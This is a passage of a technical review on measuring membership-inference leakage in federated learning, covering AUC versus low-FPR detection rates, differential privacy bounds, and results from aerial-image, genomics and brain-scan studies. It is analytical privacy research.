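
In the FedMIA tests on photographs of skin diseases, one attacker had an AUC of 0.52 but found 32.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The formula, applied in reverse, gives the best attacker against that model an AUC of at least (1 + 0.322 − 0.001)/2, or 0.66. This one result at a low FPR is enough to prove that the AUC of 0.52 understated the leak.

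No experiment can show that its attacker is the best possible one, so a measured AUC alone never gives an upper limit on how well other attackers could do. Differential privacy proofs can provide such a limit.

### Entropy thresholds against LiRA on federated aerial photographs

In *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026) give a direct example of a weak attacker missing a leak. They trained classifiers to recognise types of scene, such as farmland or harbours, in two collections of overhead photographs. UC-Merced (UCM) has 2,100 images in 21 classes, and the Aerial Image Dataset (AID) has about 10,000 in 30 classes.

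They set aside 30% of each dataset for validation and randomly split the rest into members and non-members 32 times, training a model on the members each time. They attacked every model with thresholds on the entropy and the modified entropy, and with LiRA, using the other 31 models as shadow models. For federated training, they divided the members equally among ten clients for UCM and 20 for AID, and trained for ten rounds.

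They compared eight training strategies, including centralised training, purely local training and federated averaging (FedAvg). FedProx penalises a client for moving far from the global model. FedFT and FedProxFT exchange only each class's average features, which are short lists of numbers that a network computes from the images. FedFFT and FedMFT exchange both features and weights. The table gives the AID results, with TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%.

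| Training | Accuracy | Entropy: AUC, TPR | Modified entropy: AUC, TPR | LiRA: AUC, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 93.4% | 0.632, 1.8% | 0.635, 0.0% | 0.689, 7.12% |
| FedAvg | 84.4% | 0.553, 0.0% | 0.561, 1.6% | 0.600, 6.30% |
| FedProx | 85.0% | 0.545, 1.5% | 0.549, 0.0% | 0.609, 6.16% |
| FedFT | 74.6% | 0.524, 0.1% | 0.526, 1.0% | 0.580, 5.90% |
| FedProxFT | 75.4% | 0.522, 1.8% | 0.522, 1.7% | 0.583, 6.16% |
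| FedFFT | 87.2% | 0.568, 0.4% | 0.551, 0.0% | 0.597, 6.34% |
| FedMFT | 86.0% | 0.553, 0.0% | 0.551, 0.0% | 0.611, 6.17% |
| Local only | 71.2% | 0.518, 0.0% | 0.528, 0.0% | 0.542, 5.26% |

An auditor who tested FedAvg with entropy alone would get an AUC of 0.553 and find no members at the low FPR. LiRA's AUC on the same models is only 0.047 higher, but at that FPR it finds 63 times as many members as random guessing would. On the locally trained models, LiRA's AUC is just 0.542, yet its TPR is still above 5%.

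The UCM models leaked more, probably because they had fewer training images. Both entropy attackers had a TPR of 0.0% for every strategy.

| Training | Accuracy | Entropy AUC | LiRA AUC | LiRA TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.1% | 0.752 | 0.785 | 8.71% |
| FedAvg | 87.3% | 0.642 | 0.695 | 7.55% |
| FedProx | 88.5% | 0.643 | 0.703 | 7.01% |
| FedFT | 90.3% | 0.590 | 0.653 | 6.53% |
| FedProxFT | 89.2% | 0.589 | 0.641 | 6.80% |
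| FedFFT | 92.5% | 0.591 | 0.626 | 6.53% |
| FedMFT | 93.8% | 0.595 | 0.649 | 6.60% |
| Local only | 79.1% | 0.544 | 0.565 | 5.71% |

These TPRs depend on few non-members. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the splits, but if they were half and half, each AID model had about 3,500 non-members, and an FPR of 0.1% allows three false positives. Each UCM model had about 735, so it allows none, and a single unusual photograph could shift the result. An attacker with a true FPR of 0.4% would still produce no false positives among 735 non-members about one time in 20. Pooling the scores of all 32 models would give more non-member scores, but the same photographs would recur among them. The gap between LiRA and the entropy is probably too large and too consistent to be due to chance, but small differences between strategies, such as 6.16% and 6.30%, mean very little.

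The design probably inflates LiRA's figures somewhat. All 32 training sets come from one fixed pool of images, so they overlap, and the models are more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* shows that this shrinks the spread of the scores. If each model trains on half the pool, the variance can fall by about half, which makes a record's true AUC of 0.60 appear to be 0.64. The bias only exaggerates real leaks, because a record that leaks nothing still has an AUC of 0.5.

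The same paper finds a problem with applying one cut-off to scores pooled from many records. An overall FPR of 0.1% could come from an FPR of 10% for one record in 100 and zero for the rest, and in the paper's experiments pooling overstated the average TPR. The remedy is to rescale each record's scores using their average and spread in models that didn't train on it.

The low AUC for local training may have another cause. Duong and colleagues averaged their results over the clients, but they don't say whether they tested each client's model on only that client's images or on all clients' images. If they used all clients' images, each local AID model had trained on only one in 20 of the "members". An attacker who recognised all of those and guessed about the rest would have a TPR of about 5% and an AUC of 0.525, close to the reported 5.26% and 0.542. The attacker could then identify almost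 all of a client's own training images despite the near-chance AUC. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reported AUC is slightly higher than it would predict.

Duong and colleagues recommend FedProxFT for clients who want to cooperate with high privacy and little communication. Its AUCs are lower than FedProx's on both collections. But on AID, LiRA found 6.16% of members under both methods, and FedProxFT was almost ten points less accurate. On this evidence, exchanging features instead of weights made the average AID image harder to identify but did not protect the most exposed ones.

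### What the AUC is good for

The AUC needs no cut-off, which helps when different attackers would use different ones. *Res-MIA* uses it as the main measure for this reason. Several of the federated comparisons in the previous section were hard to interpret because they depended on how well each attacker's cut-off was set, and the AUC avoids this problem.

The AUC is also much steadier than the TPR at a low FPR when data are scarce. With 100 members and 100 non-members, an auditor can't measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, but can still estimate the AUC to within about 0.08. Knolle and colleagues could calculate an AUC for every record from 200 models, whereas Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 to measure each record's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* recommends considering the per-record AUC for this reason, but notes that it may miss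 rare leaks. Averaging over records hides the exposed patients, and calculating an AUC for each record avoids this.

One compromise is to report several measures. *LeakBoost* emphasizes the TPR and the partial AUC at low FPRs, and also reports the full AUC so that readers can compare its results with earlier work.

The full AUC is most useful for comparing versions of one model under the same attack. Suppose a federation of hospitals cuts local training from five passes per round to two, and the loss attacker's AUC on the same 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members drops from 0.62 to 0.55. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, and testing the same records both times cancels some of the error in the difference. The hospitals can therefore be fairly confident that the change reduced leakage to that attacker.

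Comparing defences this way is riskier, because a defence can weaken the attack's signal without removing the leak. When Aerni and colleagues replaced the standard attacks with adapted ones and focused on the most exposed records, the ranking of the five defences changed completely.

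## What does differential privacy guarantee that a low AUC cannot?

A low AUC measures how one attacker did against one trained model. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits every attacker, including those not yet invented. The limit depends on a parameter, ε (epsilon), and many federated systems set it so high that the guarantee permits almost perfect attacks.

### A limit on every attacker

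Differentially private training is deliberately random, so two runs on the same records give different models. Take any two training sets that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other doesn't, and take any set O of possible results. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[result in O, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in O, without the record] + δ

and if the same holds with "with" and "without" swapped. When ε is 0.1 and δ (delta) is zero, no result can be more than about 1.105 times as likely with the record as without it. The δ is a small allowance for rare failures, and most of the experiments below set it to 0.00001.

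Jayaraman and colleagues treat the definition as a limit on a statistical test between the two cases. However complicated an attacker is, it sorts the possible results of training into those that make it call the record a member and those that don't. If O is the first group, the probability on the left is the TPR for this record, the one on the right is the FPR, and

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit holds however the attacker chose O, so it covers a loss threshold, a logistic regression, an MLP and LiRA with any number of shadow models. In federated training, the "result" can include every model the attacker received in every round, if the developers calculated ε for all of them together. Because the inequality holds for each record, it also holds for the average rates over many records.

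The swapped version, applied to the results that make the attacker answer "non-member", gives a second limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

### The largest possible AUC

With δ at zero, the first limit keeps the ROC curve below a line that rises from the bottom-left corner with slope e^ε. The second keeps it below a line that reaches the top-right corner with slope e^(−ε). The two lines meet where the FPR is 1/(1 + e^ε) and the TPR is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The area under them is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, as for any curve with a single corner, so

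largest AUC = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

A program that only reports whether one record is in the data reaches this limit if its report is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). With ε = 1, the report is correct 73% of the time, and the attacker's AUC is 0.73.

| ε | Largest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Largest advantage | Largest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 | 0.731 |
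| 3 | 2.0% | 0.91 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

A small ε rules out the leaks that can occur even when the AUC is near chance. The previous section described an attacker who is certain about 0.1% of members but has an AUC of 0.5005. Certainty means an FPR of zero, so the first limit reduces to TPR ≤ δ. With δ at 0.00001, no attacker could be certain about more than 0.001% of members.

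At ε = 10, by contrast, the first limit doesn't constrain the attack until the FPR falls below one in 22,000. When ε is large, the proof doesn't rule out leakage, but that doesn't show that the model leaks.

### Why attacks usually fall short of the limit

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the limit must hold against an attacker who knows, and even chooses, the training set and the candidate records. Real attackers usually know much less.

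Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain disease. An attacker who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the remaining patient's status for certain, so the publication isn't differentially private for any finite ε. A stranger learns almost nothing about that patient from the same number.

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) defines a weaker kind of protection than differential privacy, against an attacker who knows a pool of records but not which half of them the model trained on. Differential privacy always provides this protection at the same ε, but some programs that limit this attacker to being right two times in three aren't differentially private for any finite ε. So a model with a large ε may be quite safe from outsiders. In a federation, though, some attackers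 know a lot about the training data because they supplied part of it.

### What the guarantee assumes about the other records

The definition of differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in one record, so it assumes that the other records would be the same with or without the target's. If a family of four always enrols in studies together, evidence that one of them took part is evidence that all four did. The guarantee for the whole family uses 4ε, so with ε = 1 for each record, the largest AUC an attacker can reach rises from 0.731 to 0.982.

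The same assumption affects attack experiments whose members and non-members come from different hospitals. Record-level differential privacy doesn't hide patterns that thousands of records share, so an AUC above the limit in such an experiment would not show that the guarantee had failed.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which computes each record's gradient separately and scales down any gradient longer than a fixed clipping limit. With a limit of 2, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (1.2, 1.6), while a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) stays as it is. No record can then move the sum of the gradients by more than 2. DP-SGD then adds Gaussian noise to the sum before updating the weights.

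An attacker who knew every other record could subtract those records' gradients from the sum, leaving either noise alone or noise plus one clipped gradient. *A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy* (2021) shows that the worst-case ROC curve and AUC then depend only on the ratio of the clipping limit to the standard deviation of the noise. The AUC is Φ(ratio/√2), which is the per-record formula from the previous section with equal spreads. With a clipping limit of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 4, the ratio is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.64.

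If the record takes part in 100 such steps instead of one, the attacker can combine the evidence from all of them. The ratio then grows by a factor of √100, to 5, and the AUC rises to 0.9998. Real training therefore needs more noise and random sampling of records, so that each record takes part in few steps. A calculation called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and rounds.

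Developers sometimes leave out part of this procedure. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested clipping without noise on a CIFAR-100 federation. Clipping reduced the accuracy of a client's attack from 73% to 72%. Adding a little noise, without tracking the privacy loss over the rounds, reduced it to 70%.

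### Who adds the noise

In a federation, either the clients or the server can add the noise, and the choice determines what it hides.

| | Each client adds noise | The server adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| What they clip | each record's gradient | each client's whole update |
| What the noise hides | whether one record was in a client's data | whether a client took part at all |
| Whom the clients must trust | nobody else | the server |

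Naseri and colleagues call the first "local" and the second "central" differential privacy. Client-level protection is stronger for the same ε, because hiding a whole hospital also hides each of its patients. For a hospital with 500 patients, a record-level guarantee of ε gives client-level protection only at 500ε, which is useless. But server noise protects only against people who see the averaged models. It also reduces accuracy less when there are many clients, because the same noise on the sum is 250 times smaller in an average over 1,000 phones than over four hospitals.

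Naseri and colleagues ran the white-box attacks of Nasr and colleagues on federations of four clients, with and without noise. The table gives the accuracy of the model and of the attacks. Random guessing would give an attack 50%. In an active attack, the attacker also manipulates training.

| Model | Protection | Model accuracy | Passive / active server | Passive / active client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
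| CIFAR-100 | none | 82% | 84% / 91% | 73% / 75% |
| | client noise, ε = 8.6 | 68% | 58% / 53% | 52% / 55% |
| | server noise, ε = 5.8 | 69% | – | 58% / 52% |
| Shopping styles | none | 84% | 71% / 82% | 65% / 68% |
| | client noise, ε = 8.6 | 65% | 51% / 62% | 58% / 54% |
| | server noise, ε = 5.8 | 70% | – | 53% / 55% |
| Texas hospital | none | 56% | 65% / 71% | 62% / 66% |
| | client noise, ε = 8.6 | 48% | 55% / 59% | 56% / 58% |
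| | server noise, ε = 5.8 | 45% | – | 54% / 52% |

An ε of 8.6 would allow an attacker to be right 99.98% of the time, but none of these attackers exceeded 62%. Naseri and colleagues conclude that the noise protects better than the theory guarantees and leaves the models useful, although the models lost between 8 and 19 points of accuracy. The attacks may not have been as strong as possible against noisy models. On CIFAR-100, a server that manipulated training did worse than one that only watched, and a well-adapted attacker could have avoided that loss by not manipulating anything.

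### The NIST genomics challenge

In the red-team exercise, NIST (2025) had clients add noise to their own training because the central server might be compromised. Four clients each trained a model to predict which of four colours a soybean plant's seed coat would be from its genes. The attacker was the server, which could query each client's model and had the help of one client. For each of 73 challenge records, the server had to name the client that had trained on the record, or answer that none had.

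The models came in three versions, one with no privacy protection, one with ε = 200 ("low privacy") and one with ε = 10 ("high privacy"). De Carvalho Bertoli entered the stacked attack described earlier, whose seven base attackers include a logistic regression and a neural network. He compared it with a simple rule that calls a record a member if its loss is below the average for known non-members and its confidence is above the average for the same group. The rule then picks the client whose model is most confident.

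| | No protection | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attack, accuracy | 53.42% | 38.36% | 24.66% |
| Loss-and-confidence rule, accuracy | 30.14% | 20.55% | 26.03% |
| Best entry by anyone else | 27.40% | 28.77% | 27.40% |
| Accuracy of the federated model | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

Random assignment would get about 26% right, so at ε = 10 every attack was near or below chance. The model accuracies come from a separate 50-round simulation in which de Carvalho Bertoli varied the amount of local training. At ε = 10 the model often did no better than guessing among four colours, so the noise that stopped the attacks also kept the model from learning.

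The stack's scores correspond to 39, 28 and 18 right answers out of 73 records. Its lead over the runner-up at ε = 200 could be chance, though random assignment would get 28 right only about once in 60 tries. The fall from 39 to 28 can't be attributed to the noise alone, because the protected models also used a different training algorithm and a different kind of normalisation layer, which may account for some of the protection.

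De Carvalho Bertoli also measured the TPR at low FPRs, using the colluding client's 13 members and 103 non-members. The competing attack is a version of LiRA that uses only the loss and no shadow models.

| Protection | FPR | Stacked attack | Loss-only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 46.15% | 92.31% |
| None | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 200 | 1% | 30.77% | 0% |
| ε = 200 | 3% | 38.46% | 7.69% |
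| ε = 10 | 1% or 3% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 200, the stack found four of the 13 members with one false positive, and the loss-only test found none. De Carvalho Bertoli takes this as evidence that combining several signals detects leakage that a single signal misses.

The test may overstate the stack's performance, however. Its seven base attackers had trained on 23 of this client's records, all labelled as members, and the published counts imply that these included all 13 real members. The base attackers had therefore already seen every member in the test, but only ten of the non-members, with the label "member". An attacker that remembered those 23 records and ranked them first, in random order, would find two or three members on average before its second mistake. The stack found four. It found none at ε = 10, so memory can't fully explain the result, but the evidence for a leak at ε = 200 is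 weak.

The organisers reached a different conclusion about ε = 10. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) reports that all three versions resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally, and that the best attack on the most exposed client had an 80% success rate. The organisers say that as they lowered ε, "we lost utility before we gained privacy". Attacks still worked on models that could no longer predict anything. The two accounts can both be right, because De Carvalho Bertoli's figures average over all the challenge records and NIST's 80% is for one client.

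One explanation is how NIST divided the plants among clients. To make the clients realistically different, the organisers grouped plants by two of the main patterns of variation in their genes, so an attacker could guess a plant's client partly from its relatives. *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that one competing team did something close to this. The team reasoned that soybeans from one region would have similar genomes, and trained classifiers on a compressed version of the gene data. Record-level noise can't stop an attack that relies on similarities between related plants.

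Mitchell also reports that most teams re-identified 20–30% of records even when the models had differential privacy. Since random assignment gets about 26%, that is weak evidence of a leak.

Differential privacy works best with few measurements on many individuals, but some clients here had only about 50 plants, with thousands of gene variants per plant. NIST recommends compressing the gene data before training so that a model can still learn with the noise that a small ε requires.

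### Working backwards from an attack to ε

The limit on the TPR can be rearranged so that an attack's result gives a minimum value for ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If a developer claims ε = 1 and an auditor finds 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, then ε must be at least ln(50), or 3.9, so the developer's code or calculation is wrong. An audit that gives a figure below the claimed ε does not prove the claim, because a stronger attacker might have done better. The guarantee covers attackers who choose the data, so the auditor can plant unusual records (canaries) in the training set, as Aerni and colleagues did.

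For the stacked attack at ε = 200, the TPR was 4/13 and the FPR 1/103, so the estimate is ln(0.3077/0.0097), or about 3.5. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% limit for each rate, the TPR could be as low as 11% and the FPR as high as 4.5%, which gives a minimum of about 0.9. Even this figure assumes that the members were a random selection of plants, which they weren't because of NIST's grouping.

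The number of non-members tested also limits the ε an audit can demonstrate. If an attacker labels none of m non-members as members, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/m. Even a perfect attacker can therefore show only that ε is at least about ln(m/3), which is 3.5 for 103 non-members and 5.8 for 1,000. An auditor needs about 66,000 non-members to show that ε is at least 10. No attack on the soybean data could have distinguished ε = 4 from ε = 200.

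### When the stated ε doesn't cover the data

A stated ε applies only if the program does what the proof assumes, and only to the numbers that the proof covers. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) give examples of both problems in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, where they trained models to recognise autism from brain scans of 871 people at 17 sites.

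A network trained on half of the people leaked information about who was in its training data. An attack that applied a threshold to the network's confidence reached an AUC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance, and an attack with ten shadow models reached 0.710. The network's AUC for diagnosing autism was only 0.610, lower than that of either attack.

In a separate system, each site transmits a probability for each person, and a small model combines them. Adding noise only while training this combiner left the diagnostic AUC at 0.703, with ε ≈ 6.4. However, the combiner has only two weights, and the people's probabilities remained exposed. When the researchers also added noise to the probabilities, the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.690 to 0.519. Similar noise reduced the membership-attack AUCs to 0.539 and 0.526. An auditor who looked only at the attack AUCs would think the system was nearly private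 and miss that its diagnoses were little better than chance.

Ubaida and colleagues call these budgets "illustrative rather than certified". Their privacy calculation requires clipping each record's gradient, but their program clips only the average gradient of each batch. If each record's gradient is clipped to a limit of C, one record can move the average of 32 by about C/32. Clipping only the average lets one extreme record move it by up to 2C, so noise calibrated for C/32 is up to 64 times too small.

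In the federated version, adding noise to the updates over 30 rounds reduced the diagnostic AUC from 0.630 to 0.500, which is chance, and the privacy budget was still ε ≈ 58. The paper calls that budget optimistic because averaging the sites' updates shrinks the noise from 0.8 to about 0.2. Averaging also shrinks each site's contribution, so that reason is questionable, but an ε anywhere near 58 gives no meaningful guarantee.

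Schefzik, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Integrating differential privacy into federated multi-task learning algorithms in dsMTL* that experts usually recommend an ε of at most 1, while applications use values from 0.01 to 10. Their software estimates how much one record can change the result by removing one random record in each of 100 trials and taking the largest change. It scales the noise to this estimate. With 500 patients, 100 random draws miss the most influential one about 80% of the time, and a proof of differential privacy would need the largest change over all possible patients. The researchers tested the protection only with an attacker that compares each loss with the average training loss, and that attack had little success even without noise.

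### A defence without a guarantee

Because noise reduces accuracy so much, researchers also look for defences that make known attacks fail but don't guarantee protection against others. CoFedMID (Bai and colleagues, 2026) is for groups of clients who trust one another. In each round, each client trains on only some of the classes, and on fewer as training goes on, so that the model trains on each record less often. Each client brings back some of the records it left out if they help the model, with a penalty for overconfident predictions. The clients also add noise that cancels out when the server averages their models. For example, one might add 0.07 to a weight while another subtracts 0.07.

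They tested it on the ten-client CIFAR-100 federation described earlier, with five of the clients defended. Each cell gives the attack's AUC, then its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. SeqMIA follows several measurements of each record across the rounds.

| Defence | Change in model accuracy | Loss over the rounds | FedMIA, gradient version | SeqMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.65, 10.5% | 0.82, 12.4% | 0.89, 10.6% |
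| DP-SGD | −5 points | 0.56, 16.9% | 0.53, 0.2% | 0.92, 15.7% |
| CoFedMID | −3 points | 0.50, 3.3% | 0.51, 0.5% | 0.59, 0.7% |

CoFedMID did better than DP-SGD here and lost less accuracy. AUC is also misleading in the DP-SGD row, since the loss attack's AUC fell to 0.56 while the share of members it found at a low FPR rose. When all ten clients used DP-SGD, SeqMIA reached an AUC of 0.98 and found 46.8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. If the members and non-members came from the same population, that result requires an ε of at least 6.1, so the DP-SGD guarantee here was weak at best.

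CoFedMID has no ε, so the only evidence for its protection comes from the attacks people have tried. Bai and colleagues tested one designed to defeat it. An attacker who knows which clients are in the group averages their models, which cancels the noise, and attacks the average. They judge the defence robust to this, and with half the clients defended, FedMIA's AUC was only 0.55. But at an FPR of 0.1%, it found 5.4% of members, 11 times as many as before the attacker adapted, and more than the 1.5% it found by attacking the averaged models of an undefended group.
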